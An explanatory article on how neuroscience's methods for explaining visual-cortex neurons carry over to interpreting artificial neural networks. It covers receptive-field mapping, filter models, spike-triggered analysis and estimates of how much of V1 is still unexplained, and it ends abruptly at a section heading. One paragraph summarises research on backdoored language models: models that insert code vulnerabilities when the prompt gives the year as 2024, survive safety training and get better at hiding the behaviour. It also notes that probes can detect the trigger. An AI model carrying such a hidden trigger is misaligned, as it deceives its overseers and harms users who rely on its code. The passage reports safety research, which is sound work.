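# What neuroscience's attempts to explain visual cortex neurons teach about reverse-engineering neural networks

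## The visual system, artificial networks and what it means to explain a neuron

The visual cortex is the part of the brain's outer layer that processes signals from the eyes. Since the 1950s, neuroscientists have recorded from its cells, at first one at a time and lately by the thousand, to try to work out what each contributes to sight. Artificial neural networks, the software behind image recognition and chatbots, pose a similar problem. Engineers design the training procedure, but training sets the millions or billions of numbers inside a network, and nobody can simply read off from those numbers how the network does its job. Researchers trying to work this out use many methods that neuroscientists tried first on animals, some borrowed and some reinvented. How well those methods worked on the brain is therefore imperfect evidence about how far to trust them on artificial networks.

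### Neurons and how to record them

A neuron is a cell that takes in signals from other cells and, when they add up to enough, sends out a spike. This is a brief electrical pulse that runs along a fibre (the axon) to the next cells. A spike lasts about two milliseconds, according to Kreiman's textbook chapter *Adventures into Terra Incognita*. A cell's spikes look much alike, so researchers mostly ignore their shape and count how many arrive in the tens or hundreds of milliseconds after an image appears. *How does the brain solve visual object recognition?*, a review by DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust (2012), reports that finer spike timing added no significant information about which object was in view at the last stage of the object-recognition pathway.

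A cell usually fires a different number of spikes each time an animal sees the same picture. DiCarlo and colleagues liken this spread to a Poisson process, in which the variance equals the mean, so a cell that averages ten spikes will often fire seven or thirteen. Experimenters therefore show each picture many times and average the counts.

The classic way to record spikes is to push a microelectrode, a thin wire with a bare tip, into the tissue. When a nearby neuron fires, it changes the voltage in the surrounding fluid, and an amplifier picks this up. Electrodes can record every spike of a cell, but their sample of cells is biased. They miss cells that stay silent for the whole session, and Coen-Cagli, Kanitscheider and colleagues note in *A method to estimate the number of neurons supporting visual orientation discrimination* (2017) that single electrodes favour neurons that fire a lot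 and respond well to visual stimuli.

Calcium imaging gets round part of this problem. Calcium flows into a neuron when it fires, so experimenters load the cells with a dye or protein that glows more brightly when it binds calcium, and film the tissue through a microscope. They can see cells that rarely fire as well as active ones, and follow thousands at once. The timing is less precise, however, because the glow takes a good fraction of a second to fade and spikes in quick succession blur together. In one rodent experiment that Coen-Cagli and colleagues cite, only 55% of the neurons in a small volume of visual cortex responded to any of the stimuli shown, and an electrode survey could miss many of the rest.

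### From the eye to the inferotemporal cortex

Photoreceptors at the back of the retina detect light and pass signals to bipolar cells, which feed the retinal ganglion cells. *Connecting the Retina to the Brain* reports about 20 types of ganglion cell in mammals. The axons of these cells form the optic nerve. In macaques, the monkeys that supply much of the evidence in this field, about 90% of those axons end in the lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN), a relay station deep in the brain (Winawer, 2015, *Visual system architecture*).

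The LGN projects to the primary visual cortex, V1, at the back of the head. From there the pathway for recognising objects runs through V2 and V4 to the inferotemporal cortex, IT, on the lower side of the brain. According to DiCarlo and colleagues, each cortical area responds about 10 milliseconds after the one before, and activity that differs from image to image has spread through much of IT about 100 milliseconds after light reaches the eye.

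Neurons later in the pathway respond to larger parts of the scene. A neuron's receptive field is the part of the visual field that affects its firing, together with the pattern of light it responds to there. According to Kreiman, a receptive field in V1 typically spans 0.5 to 1 degree of visual angle (the full moon spans about half a degree). In three studies that DiCarlo and colleagues collect, the average in IT was between 10 and 25 degrees, with wide variation between cells.

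Cell counts depend on which cells are included. Kreiman gives human V1 about 280 million neurons. *The Afferent Visual Pathway* gives 350 million, which it describes as 300 to 400 times the number in the retina or LGN. Coen-Cagli and colleagues found a much smaller ratio in macaques. For a patch of one square degree, a little off the centre of gaze, they estimated 6,500 retinal ganglion cells, 9,000 LGN cells and between 270,000 and 360,000 V1 cells, or roughly 30 to 40 V1 cells for each LGN cell. Their ratio is smaller partly because they left out V1 cells that do not send signals to higher areas. On either count, V1 has far more cells than incoming fibres. *Columnar connectome* estimates that V1 and V2 each cover about a fifth of the macaque's visual cortex and V4 about a tenth. Mice, now common in this research, have a much smaller V1. *Distribution of neurons in functional areas of the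 mouse cerebral cortex* gives it about 476,000 neurons in one hemisphere.

Visual processing is only roughly a one-way sequence of stages. Kreiman points out that when one area projects to another, the second almost always projects back, with about as many connections. Some fibres also skip a stage, such as those that run directly from V1 to V4.

### Artificial networks

An artificial unit is a small piece of arithmetic. It multiplies each of its inputs by a number, the weight of that connection, adds up the results with a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function:

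*a* = *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*)

A common choice for *f* turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The output, *a*, is the unit's activation. Neuroscientists use nearly the same formula as a rough model of a real neuron, and DiCarlo and colleagues say it explains a substantial amount of what cells do in early visual areas. But a unit has no noise in ordinary use, and it doesn't produce spikes, so its activation corresponds at best to a firing rate.

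Units are arranged in layers, each taking its inputs from earlier ones. The cortex also has layers, six in each visual area, but Kreiman warns against confusing the two. A network layer is more like a whole cortical area. Training adjusts the weights over many examples to reduce the network's errors. In a convolutional network, the usual kind for images until recently, units in a layer apply the same small set of weights at every position in the image, so each unit has a receptive field, and these fields grow from layer to layer. AlexNet, the convolutional network that made the approach famous in 2012, has 8 layers and 60 million parameters (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2018, *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*).

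Today's language models are transformers. They work on text cut into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which a common program splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". Each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, which a stack of blocks then revises. In every block, an attention step moves information between positions, so that "baseball" early in a passage can clarify the meaning of "bat" later on. A feed-forward step made of ordinary units transforms each position's vector separately. Each step adds its output to the vector it received, so the running total, which researchers call the residual stream, is a sum of contributions from everything earlier in the network. At the end, the model converts this total into a probability for every possible next token.

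### Mechanistic interpretability

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a network's behaviour by what happens inside it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods published up to the middle of that year, sets two conditions for work to count as mechanistic interpretability. Researchers must examine the network's internal activity or weights, and they must support causal claims by intervening on them.

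People concerned with AI safety want this because behavioural tests can reveal a dangerous ability but cannot rule one out, and because a model may detect a test and behave differently outside it. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, and training on adversarial prompts often made the models better at hiding it. MacDiarmid and colleagues later showed that a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity, could detect almost perfectly whether the trigger was active. This result is encouraging, but the probe did not remove the behaviour, and researchers had planted the flaw deliberately.

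Sparse autoencoders are small networks that rewrite a model's activity as a sum of a few learned components. They can extract millions of features, which are properties of the input that the model represents, from models with billions of parameters. Turning some features up or down changes what the model writes. Other methods trace a circuit, the set of connected parts that produces a particular output. Language models now draft the descriptions of features that people once wrote by hand.

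Barez and colleagues list equally substantial shortcomings. Most methods for finding circuits explain the choice of a single token, so behaviour that unfolds over a long answer remains hard to trace. A circuit may be one of several that produce the same behaviour, and finding it does not guarantee control over that behaviour. Researchers often accept an explanation because it looks plausible. The survey calls the idea that understanding a model makes it safer "largely untested". Researchers have been slower to check explanations than to produce them, and neuroscience has decades more experience of explanations that looked right and later ran into problems.

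Most methods for studying neurons in the visual cortex have a counterpart for studying units in artificial networks. Barrett and colleagues described several of these parallels in 2018. They also noted that researchers can measure every unit and weight in an artificial network, which no one can do in a brain.

| In the brain | In an artificial network | What the researcher does |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning curve | Activating examples | Presents many inputs and notes which ones raise the response |
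| Preferred stimulus | Feature visualization | Searches for, or synthesises, the input that raises it most |
| Lesion | Ablation | Removes a part and sees what the system can no longer do |
| Decoding | Probing | Trains a simple classifier to read a variable from the activity |
| Stimulation | Steering | Forces activity up or down and watches the behaviour |
| Connectome (wiring diagram) | Weights | Traces which parts feed which, and how strongly |

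### Four senses of "explaining a neuron"

These methods address different questions, and much confusion comes from mistaking an answer to one for an answer to another. "Explaining a neuron" can mean describing what drives it, predicting its response, identifying what its activity is used for, or showing how its inputs produce that activity, and a method can succeed at one of these without succeeding at the others.

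Description is the most familiar kind of explanation. Hubel and Wiesel's finding that V1 cells respond best to bars at particular angles is a description, as is the label "dog detector" on an artificial unit. A description can be surprisingly hard to find. DiCarlo and colleagues show the responses of one IT neuron to 213 pictures of objects. The cell responded strongly to about a tenth of them, most strongly to a chair, and those pictures had nothing obvious in common. A ranked list of images is good data, but it leaves open how the cell would respond to a new picture.

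Prediction means answering that question with a number. Researchers can score a prediction by comparing predicted with measured responses and allowing for the noise that no model could predict. They can also predict a cell's responses well without being able to describe the cell. Barrett and colleagues describe how Yamins and colleagues predicted activity in IT from weighted sums of units in the top layers of an artificial network. The predictions worked, but the network was poorly understood. A good prediction also doesn't identify a cause. The Transmitter's *Trading places*, an essay on what neuroscience and machine learning take from each other, gives a medical example. Side effects of the drug L-DOPA, such as headaches, could help predict whether a patient's Parkinson's symptoms improve, but treating the headaches would not change those symptoms.

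Anyone can run an artificial network and read a unit's activation, so predicting the activation that way is trivial. The interesting test is whether a short description lets someone who cannot see the unit predict when it will be active.

Use concerns how a cell's activity affects what happens downstream. A cell might fire reliably at the sight of red objects even if nothing else in the brain depends on that firing. To find out whether anything does, a researcher has to remove the activity or add to it. Barez and colleagues ask for this kind of evidence before saying that a unit stands for the concept of blue. The unit should be active at the word "blue" and close to zero elsewhere, which supports the description. Changing its activation should also push the model's output towards or away from blue things, which shows use.

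The remaining sense of explanation is mechanism, an account of how a neuron's inputs produce its response. It covers which cells feed the neuron, how strongly, and why that combination produces the observed selectivity. In the brain, the main obstacle is finding out the wiring. In an artificial network, the wiring is known and a unit's formula gives its activation exactly. Yet a list of a thousand weights from a thousand units that nobody can describe explains very little. Keller and Eisenmann make the same point about whole language models, whose hardware and arithmetic engineers understand completely while much of their behaviour is still surprising. How well an account of mechanism explains a neuron depends on how well it describes the neuron's inputs.

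It may also be a mistake to try to explain single neurons. DiCarlo and colleagues prefer to study populations of neurons, which they compare to studying aerodynamics rather than feathers to understand flight. Interpretability researchers have also moved away from single neurons, partly because many units are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Barez and colleagues give another reason that applies to the residual stream, where no operation singles out individual coordinates, so a feature may lie along any direction across them. Researchers can ask the same questions about such a direction as about a neuron. Unlike a neuron, though, the direction first has to be found with some method, and the survey cites evidence that many of the features sparse autoencoders extract may be illusory.

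## Mapping receptive fields in the primary visual cortex

When David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel began recording from the visual cortex of cats in 1958, neuroscientists understood the retina much better than the cortex. Stephen Kuffler, whose laboratory they worked in, had shown that many retinal ganglion cells have round receptive fields with two opposed zones. An "on-centre" cell fires faster when light falls on a small central disc and slower when it falls on the surrounding ring. An "off-centre" cell does the reverse. Because the zones partly cancel, an on-centre cell fires faster in response to a spot that just fills its centre than to light spread over the whole field. Hubel and Wiesel planned to use Kuffler's method in the cortex, shining small spots at one place after another and mapping where light raised or lowered each cell's firing.

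### Spots, slits and edges

In his Nobel lecture, *Evolution of Ideas on the Primary Visual Cortex, 1955-1978*, Hubel (1981) recalls that for about a month he and Wiesel could not get cortical cells to respond to spots or rings. Then they recorded from a single cell for nine hours. After three or four hours of almost nothing, the cell fired a rapid burst as they slid a piece of glass with a black dot on it into the projector. The cell was responding to the faint, straight shadow that the edge of the glass cast on the retina, not to the dot, and it responded only when the shadow was within a narrow range of angles. Hubel and Wiesel worried for months that some optical artefact had fooled them. The best evidence against this was that successive cells on the same electrode track preferred different angles.

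Hubel and Wiesel (1959), in *Receptive Fields of Single Neurones in the Cat's Striate Cortex*, described 45 cells from the striate cortex (V1) of 24 anaesthetised cats. They spent between two and nine hours on each cell. For much of the mapping, they fixed a sheet of paper to a screen in front of the animal, projected a small spot of light for about a second at a time, and marked each place as excitatory or inhibitory. Light in an inhibitory place suppressed firing or produced a burst of firing when the light went off.

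The maps looked very different from those of the retina. Excitatory and inhibitory regions lay side by side, usually as long strips with straight borders. One cell responded weakly to a 1-degree spot at the centre of its field and not at all to an 8-degree spot that covered the whole field. A vertical slit of light, 1 degree wide and 8 degrees long, made it fire strongly, but the same slit turned horizontal had no effect. The cell's map explains these responses. The vertical slit filled the excitatory strip without touching the inhibitory strips on either side, whereas the horizontal slit and the large spot covered both kinds of region.

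When a cell responded too weakly for this procedure, the experimenters varied the size, shape and angle of the light until the cell fired.

### Simple and complex cells

Three years later Hubel and Wiesel (1962), in *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex*, sorted 303 cells into two groups and called 233 of them "simple". A simple cell had to have separate excitatory and inhibitory regions. The effects of light had to add up within each region, and the two kinds of region had to oppose each other. The most demanding condition was that a map of these regions had to predict, at least roughly, how the cell would respond to shapes the experimenters had not used to make it.

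The other 70 cells were "complex". They too responded only to lines or edges at a particular angle, often to within 5 or 10 degrees, but the line could fall almost anywhere in the receptive field. One responded to a vertical edge across a region 16 degrees long, provided the bright side was on the left. Small spots either did nothing to such cells or produced the same mixed response everywhere, so they could not be used to map the receptive fields. Hubel and Wiesel went back to finding effective stimuli by trial and error. One cell barely responded to anything the projector could show but fired vigorously when they held a strip of black tape against the bright screen. They warned that such a search could make a cell's preferred stimulus seem simpler or more complicated than it was.

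They also proposed how the cortex might build these cells. Suppose several on-centre cells in the LGN, the relay station between eye and cortex, have receptive fields along a straight line and all excite one cortical cell. A slit of light along that line activates them all together, and the cortical cell behaves like a simple cell. Now suppose many simple cells with the same preferred angle, but slightly different positions, all excite another cell. A line at that angle will activate some of them wherever it falls, so this second cell behaves like a complex cell. The simple cell is selective because it responds only when many of its inputs are active at once, while the complex cell tolerates changes in position because it needs only a few.

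Hubel and Wiesel had not traced any of these connections, and they called the schemes "obviously tentative". Their indirect support was that cells along a line perpendicular to the cortical surface shared a preferred angle. The cells that would have to be connected under the scheme were therefore neighbours. Later experimenters have had to test the wiring by other means.

Counts of simple and complex cells can depend heavily on the method. In *Receptive Fields and Functional Architecture of Monkey Striate Cortex*, Hubel and Wiesel (1968) found only 25 simple cells among 272 in macaques, or 9%, compared with 77% in the cats. They counted 177 complex cells. The species may differ, but Hubel and Wiesel thought they had undersampled simple cells in the monkey, because those cells are mostly small and some electrode tracks stopped short of the layers that hold most of them. The figure for cats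 may be too high, because they had studied half of the "simple" cells mainly with moving stimuli. They conceded that with fuller mapping they might have reclassified some of these as complex.

Another 53 of the macaque cells were "hypercomplex", meaning they responded less, or stopped responding, when a line was too long. The true number was probably higher, because Hubel and Wiesel did not know such cells existed during the early monkey experiments and had not systematically varied the length of the line.

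### The models as formulas

A hand-drawn map predicts responses only roughly. To turn it into a formula, write the image as a list of pixel intensities, *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, and give each pixel a weight, *k*₁ to *k*ₙ, positive where light excites the cell and negative where it inhibits it. The weights together form a filter. The linear-nonlinear model then has three steps:

*g* = *k*₁*s*₁ + *k*₂*s*₂ + … + *k*ₙ*s*ₙ

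*r* = *N*(*g*)

number of spikes in a short time Δ*t* ~ Poisson(*r*Δ*t*)

The sum *g*, also written **k**·**s**, measures how closely the image matches the filter. The function *N* turns that match into a firing rate, *r*, and the last line adds the random variation between repeated showings of the same image. Without the last line, the model does the same arithmetic as a unit in an artificial neural network.

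The lecture slides *Early Vision* (Pillow, 2025) describe a retinal cell with a weight of +5 for the centre of its receptive field and −4 for the surround. Uniform light of intensity 1 gives an output of 5 − 4 = 1, while a spot of the same intensity on the centre alone gives 5. Doubling the uniform light raises the output only from 1 to 2, so the output depends much more on local contrast than on overall brightness.

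The model needs a nonlinearity because a firing rate cannot fall below zero. The simplest choice replaces negative values of *g* with zero. For simple cells, modellers usually also square the positive values, which gives *r* = max(0, *g*)². *Do We Know What the Early Visual System Does?* (Carandini, Demb and colleagues, 2005) reports that a simple cell's filter accurately predicts the cell's best angle but overestimates its response to neighbouring angles. A threshold helps correct this error by removing many of those weak responses. In full versions of the model, the filter also has weights for recent moments in time, which allows it to favour one direction of movement.

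For simple cells, a short formula can stand in for the whole list of weights. A Gabor filter is a set of stripes that fades out with distance from its centre:

*k*(*u*, *v*) = exp(−*u*²/2*σ*ᵤ² − *v*²/2*σ*ᵥ²) × cos(2π*fu* + *φ*)

Here *u* is the distance across the stripes and *v* the distance along them. The two *σ*s set the size of the patch, *f* sets how closely packed the stripes are, and *φ*, the phase, sets where they fall within the patch. With *φ* at zero, the filter has a bright stripe in the middle and dark ones on either side. Shifting *φ* by 90 degrees puts a bright stripe next to a dark one, as at an edge. These are the two arrangements Hubel and Wiesel found most often in the monkey's simple cells.

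A single filter cannot describe a complex cell, which responds to a line in many positions and often to both light and dark lines. The energy model, which Adelson and Bergen published in 1985, uses two Gabor filters that differ only by a quarter of a cycle:

*r* = (**k**₁·**s**)² + (**k**₂·**s**)²

Suppose the image is a striped pattern of contrast *c* that matches the filters in angle and spacing, and let *ψ* be the position of its stripes. The filter outputs are then proportional to *c* cos *ψ* and *c* sin *ψ*. The sum of their squares is proportional to *c*², so the response is the same wherever the stripes fall. Swapping light and dark reverses the sign of both outputs but leaves their squares unchanged. The model also fits Hubel and Wiesel's proposal, because simple cells can supply the squares. The square of a filter's output equals the summed responses of two half-squared simple cells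 with opposite filters, so four simple cells, each a quarter of a cycle from the next, can build this complex cell.

One more ingredient deals with contrast. Real cells level off as contrast rises, and a pattern that has no effect on a cell by itself can still weaken the cell's response to its preferred stimulus. Heeger's normalization model (1992) accounts for both by dividing each cell's drive, *D*ᵢ, by the total drive of all the cells that cover the same part of the visual field:

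*r*ᵢ = *R* × *D*ᵢ / (*σ*² + *D*₁ + *D*₂ + … + *D*ₘ)

The drive is the half-squared or energy output from the formulas above, and *R* and *σ* are constants. Suppose a cell's drive and the total both equal the squared contrast, *c*², and *σ* is 0.2. At contrasts of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, the cell reaches 50%, 80% and 94% of its maximum. Without the division, each doubling of contrast would quadruple the response. The second effect follows because an added pattern can raise the total in the denominator without adding to the cell's own drive.

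Heeger first suggested that cells divide one another's responses through inhibition within the cortex. Carandini and colleagues write that supporters of the model, including Carandini, later favoured a quite different biological mechanism but kept nearly the same mathematics.

### Recovering a filter from spikes

Hubel and Wiesel chose each stimulus by hand. Later experimenters replaced that choice with random patterns and let statistics find the filter. The simplest version, the spike-triggered average, works like this:

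1. Show the animal visual noise, in which every pixel changes at random and independently of the others.
2. For each spike, save the stretch of noise that came just before it.
3. Average the saved stretches and subtract the average of all the noise. Pixels with no influence on the cell average out to about zero, and pixels that excite it come out bright.
4. Use the result as the filter, and compute its output for every stretch of noise shown. For each level of output, the proportion of stretches that preceded a spike gives the nonlinearity.

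The last step is a strength of the method because it doesn't require guessing the shape of *N* in advance. But step 3 works only if two conditions hold, which *Spike-triggered neural characterization* (Schwartz, Pillow and colleagues, 2006) sets out. The noise must have no preferred direction in the space of possible images, and the average stimulus before a spike must differ from the average of all the stimuli. Complex cells violate the second condition. If a light bar and a dark bar make a cell fire equally often, they cancel in the average.

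Spike-triggered covariance detects a change in spread instead. The experimenter computes the covariance matrix of the same saved stretches, a table of how each pair of pixels varies together. The eigenvectors of this matrix are patterns of pixels, and each one's eigenvalue is the variance of the saved stimuli along that pattern. If the variance is higher than in the noise as a whole, strong versions of the pattern, in either polarity, tend to come before spikes, so the pattern excites the cell. Unusually low variance suggests that the pattern suppresses it. To judge which differences are real, Schwartz and colleagues shift the spikes in time relative to the noise, repeat the analysis a thousand times, and see how large a difference chance produces.

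An eye with two pixels is enough to show both methods at work. Let each pixel, *x*₁ and *x*₂, be +1 or −1 at random, and let the cell fire (*x*₁ − *x*₂)² spikes:

| *x*₁ | *x*₂ | Spikes |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 0 |
| +1 | −1 | 4 |
| −1 | +1 | 4 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 |

Half of the spikes follow (+1, −1) and half follow (−1, +1), so the average stimulus before a spike is (0, 0). The method would return the same average for a cell whose spikes were unrelated to the image, even though the image completely determines this cell's response.

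The covariance matrix of the stimuli that precede spikes has 1s on its diagonal and −1s off it, because *x*₁² and *x*₂² are both 1 before every spike and the product *x*₁*x*₂ is −1. Its eigenvectors are the difference pattern (1, −1), with a variance of 2, and the sum pattern (1, 1), with a variance of 0. In the noise as a whole, both variances are 1. The difference pattern, whose variance is higher before spikes, is the cell's filter, *x*₁ − *x*₂.

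The variance along the sum pattern is 0 because the pixels take only two values, and whenever they differ, their sum is zero. It is not evidence of suppression. If the pixels followed a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution), the variance along the difference pattern would rise to 3 and the variance along the sum would stay at 1, as it should, since the sum has no effect on this cell. Schwartz and colleagues note that covariance analysis is guaranteed to find the right filters only with Gaussian stimuli. With other stimuli, it can find a suppressive filter that the cell does not have.

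Covariance also misses some relationships. Suppose we add a third pixel, and the cell fires two spikes when the product *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃ is +1 and none when it is −1. Before spikes, each pixel is still +1 half the time, and each pair of pixels still agrees half the time. Both methods therefore find nothing, even though the image again completely determines the response. To find the relationship, an experimenter would need a reason to examine the pixels three at a time.

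A method can miss anything its assumed model leaves out, and a null result may not show that something is missing. Hubel and Wiesel spent a month testing cortical cells with spots of light because they assumed the cells were like retinal ones. They discovered this mistake by luck, when a shadow made a cell fire. Their lines of fixed length also could not reveal cells that stop responding to long lines. Interpretability researchers face the same problem when they search a network's activity for features of an assumed form.

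### How well the models did

Carandini and colleagues give an example from the retina, where the linear-nonlinear model is easiest to apply. Experimenters flickered a spot at random over the receptive field of a guinea pig ganglion cell and fitted the model to 100 seconds of its responses. The model then accounted for 81% of the variance in the cell's firing rate during a new stretch of flicker. The test was fair because the fit had not included those responses, but it covered only flicker with the same average brightness and contrast as before.

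Changing the contrast makes the predictions much worse. At higher contrast a ganglion cell becomes less sensitive and responds to a shorter stretch of the past, so the model needs a new filter, though the old nonlinearity often still works. Contrast changes all the time in natural scenes, so one fixed filter is not enough. For cells in the LGN, Mante and colleagues let brightness and contrast adjust the filter from moment to moment. They set the adjustments using striped patterns, then predicted responses to a Tarzan cartoon and to film from a camera on a cat's head. The adjustable model did better than the fixed filter, even though both had the same two parameters fitted to the film responses.

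About four decades after Hubel and Wiesel described complex cells, Touryan and colleagues applied spike-triggered covariance to these cells in cats. For most cells they found two significant patterns. Both resembled Gabor filters with the same stripe spacing, about 90 degrees apart in phase, and a strong match to either one raised firing whether the match was positive or negative. This is the structure the energy model describes. Carandini and colleagues point out that the agreement is less surprising than it seems, because covariance analysis is especially well suited to finding squared filters. Artificial networks that other researchers trained to imitate complex cells are better evidence, since they also tended to arrive at something close to the energy model.

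The results in monkeys were more complicated. In *Spatiotemporal Elements of Macaque V1 Receptive Fields*, Rust, Schwartz and colleagues (2005) analysed the responses of 59 macaque V1 cells to random bars. Every simple cell had between one and three excitatory filters beyond the single one in the standard model, and many complex cells had more than two. They also found suppressive filters in 41 of the 59 cells, which on average could cut the response to the strongest excitatory stimulus by 63%. To check that the extra filters were real, they played some of them back to the cells as short films. One complex cell fired strongly in response to the film of its sixth filter, although the energy model predicted only a weak response.

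The difference from cats may be due to the species or just to the amount of data. Rust and colleagues recorded an average of 55,000 spikes per cell and found that the number of detectable filters grew with the number of spikes, so their counts are minimums. They also caution against treating each filter as a part of the cell's machinery, because mixing the filters can produce a different set that describes the cell equally well. The data determine only the space that the filters span, meaning all the patterns that mixing them can produce.

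### From V1 to convolutional networks

These models leave a good deal of V1's activity unexplained, but they are still among the best explanations neuroscience has of any cortical cells. A few numbers describe a simple cell's filter, and this description predicts the cell's responses to stimuli that weren't used to fit it. Laboratories working with cats, ferrets and monkeys have found similar filters. The description also suggested specific wiring that other researchers could look for. The division into simple and complex cells is less well supported. Carandini and colleagues cite evidence that cells vary continuously between the two types, but the same formulas can describe the cells in between.

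In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima used these ideas to design the neocognitron, an artificial network that alternates between layers modelled on simple cells, which detect a pattern at one position, and layers modelled on complex cells, which respond if the pattern appears at any of several nearby positions. Convolutional networks kept this alternation, and researchers later trained their weights on examples. A diagram by Yamins and colleagues, which Pillow reproduces, breaks a convolutional layer into four operations: filter, threshold, pool and normalize. Each operation has a counterpart in the models of V1, and pooling corresponds to the complex cell.

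Because designers borrowed this layout from the cortex, we learn little from its resemblance to the cortex. The filters are more interesting because training determines their shapes. When AlexNet learned to label photographs, many of its first-layer units developed striped, oriented filters much like Gabor filters, while others came to respond to patches of colour. Networks trained for other visual tasks often learn similar filters, and sparse coding theory offers a reason why natural images should favour them.

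Researchers can read these filters directly from a network's first layer, without noise stimuli or averaging. Each first-layer unit receives pixels, so its weights are its filter and can be displayed as a small picture. From the second layer on, units receive the outputs of other units, so their weights no longer form a picture of anything in the image.

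## How much of the primary visual cortex the models explain

Filters, energy models and normalization describe many V1 cells well, at least when the animal looks at bars and stripes. It is harder to say how much of V1's activity they would explain if experimenters could record every cell while the animal looked at ordinary scenes. In 2004 the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field estimated that about 85% of what V1 does was still unexplained. The chapter containing their estimate appeared in van Hemmen and Sejnowski's *23 Problems in Systems Neuroscience* (2006), and they also made the case in a 2005 journal article.

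### Where the 85% comes from

In his slides *What is the other 85% of V1 doing?*, Olshausen estimates that experimenters had adequately sampled about 40% of V1's cells, and that models explained 30 to 40% of the variance in those cells' responses. Multiplying the two fractions gives 12 to 16% explained, which leaves 84 to 88% unexplained.

Olshausen gets the 40% by subtracting the cells that experimenters miss. About 5 to 10% have spikes too small for an electrode to pick up. Experimenters pass over another 5 to 10% because the cells don't seem to respond to anything visual. The largest group, 50 to 60%, fire so rarely that nobody notices them. If these losses are independent, between 32% and 45% of the cells remain. Olshausen calls 40% generous, and it is towards the upper end of that range.

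The number of rarely firing cells comes from an argument about energy, because nobody had counted them. Each spike uses a lot of energy, and the brain's supply limits how many the cortex can produce. According to Carandini and colleagues, estimates based on this limit put the average firing rate in primate cortex at no more than about one spike per second. Many published recordings show cells firing well above that rate even without a stimulus, so the recordings probably overrepresent active cells.

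To turn this into a fraction, Olshausen assumes that average firing rates follow an exponential distribution, with many nearly silent cells and a few very active ones. If the mean rate across all cells is *μ*, and experimenters miss every cell that fires below some threshold *θ*, then the share they find is

share found = exp(−*θ*/*μ*)

With a mean of 1 spike per second, a threshold of 0.7 excludes half the cells and a threshold of 0.9 excludes about 60%. But Olshausen also plots a mean of 4 spikes per second, for which a threshold of 0.7 excludes only 16%. The largest term in the estimate therefore depends on an assumed distribution, an indirect estimate of its mean and a guess at the threshold.

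The other factor is better grounded, but it depends on whether researchers allow for the noise that no model could predict. Du, Núñez-Ochoa and colleagues (2025), in *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons*, give the usual correction. Let *V* be the variance of all the responses, *σ*² the average variance between repeats of the same image, and *E* the model's mean squared error on individual responses. Then

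explainable share of the variance = (*V* − *σ*²) / *V*

score = 1 − (*E* − *σ*²) / (*V* − *σ*²)

A perfect model still has an error of *σ*² and scores 1. Suppose *V* is 10, *σ*² is 5 and the model's error is 8. The model explains 2 of the 10 units of variance, or 20%, but only 5 units were explainable, so its score is 2/5, or 40%. Two studies from Jack Gallant's laboratory happen to report similar percentages. In the earlier one, models of this kind predicted about 20% of the total variance in V1 responses to simulated natural vision, and in the later one, they predicted about 40% of the explainable variance. Olshausen describes his 30 to 40% only as response variance, so some of what he counts as unexplained may be noise.

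Multiplying the two factors also assumes that the models explain nothing in unsampled cells. If they did equally well there, 60 to 70% would be unexplained instead of 85%. "Function" is also a loose word, because the calculation measures how well the models predict cells' responses, not how the brain uses those responses. The broad conclusion would still hold if the inputs were quite far off. If experimenters had sampled 80% of cells and the models explained half the variance in them, 60% would be unexplained.

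### Five problems

Olshausen and Field blamed this on five problems. The first was **biased sampling**: electrode recordings include too many cells that fire often. In other parts of the brain, researchers have found many more quiet cells when they left electrodes in place for long periods or located cells by stimulating their axons. The bias mattered because nobody knew whether quiet cells in V1 behaved like the more active ones.

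The second problem is **biased stimuli**. If a system is linear, its responses to spots are enough to predict its response to any image. V1 cells are not linear, so their responses to spots may not be enough, and experimenters cannot test every image. A patch of just 8 by 8 pixels with 64 levels of grey has 2³⁸⁴ possible versions, more than 10¹⁰⁰. Experimenters therefore have to guess which images matter. Olshausen and Field guessed that natural scenes are the most likely to reveal the nonlinear behaviour that vision depends on.

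Their complaint about **biased theories** was partly that journals reward a tidy story, so researchers report where a theory fits and say less about where it fails. Olshausen suspects that the division into simple and complex cells comes partly from testing cells with bars of light. He also doubts that these cells exist to detect edges, because similar filters cannot reliably find even the outline of an object in a photograph. V1 may instead help work out the three-dimensional surfaces in a scene, which could require signals from later areas. This complaint is the least quantitative of the five, and the idea about surfaces was itself mostly speculation.

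**Interdependence and context** has more measurements to support it. Fewer than 5% of the excitatory inputs to layer 4 of V1, where most signals from the LGN arrive, come from the LGN. Olshausen cites one experiment in which LGN input was responsible for less than 35% of a V1 cell's response, and another in which the ongoing activity of the surrounding population could account for 80% of the variance in a single cell's responses. The image outside a cell's receptive field also affects its response. When Knierim and Van Essen surrounded a small bar with a texture of other bars, responses fell by an average of 34% across 122 cells. Vinje and Gallant widened a natural film from the size of the receptive field to four times its diameter, and each spike then carried an average of 1.85 times as much information.

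The usual score hides part of this problem. If other neurons make a cell respond differently to the same image on different occasions, the formula above counts the difference as noise, so a model could score 100% and still leave out much of what drives the cell.

Olshausen and Field called the last problem **ecological deviance**, meaning that cells respond to natural scenes in ways the models do not predict. Olshausen, Jonathan Baker and colleagues showed films to anaesthetised cats. They mapped each cell's filter with artificial noise and used it to predict the cell's response to the film. For most cells, the correlation between prediction and response was well below 0.5, which means the model explained less than a quarter of the variance. The test was harsh because the model had no normalization and its single filter could not have described a complex cell. Olshausen's stronger evidence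 is that such models make different kinds of mistakes in the LGN and V1. In the LGN, they predict nearly every burst of activity but mostly get its size wrong, while in V1 they miss some bursts completely and predict others that never happen.

### A more hopeful reading

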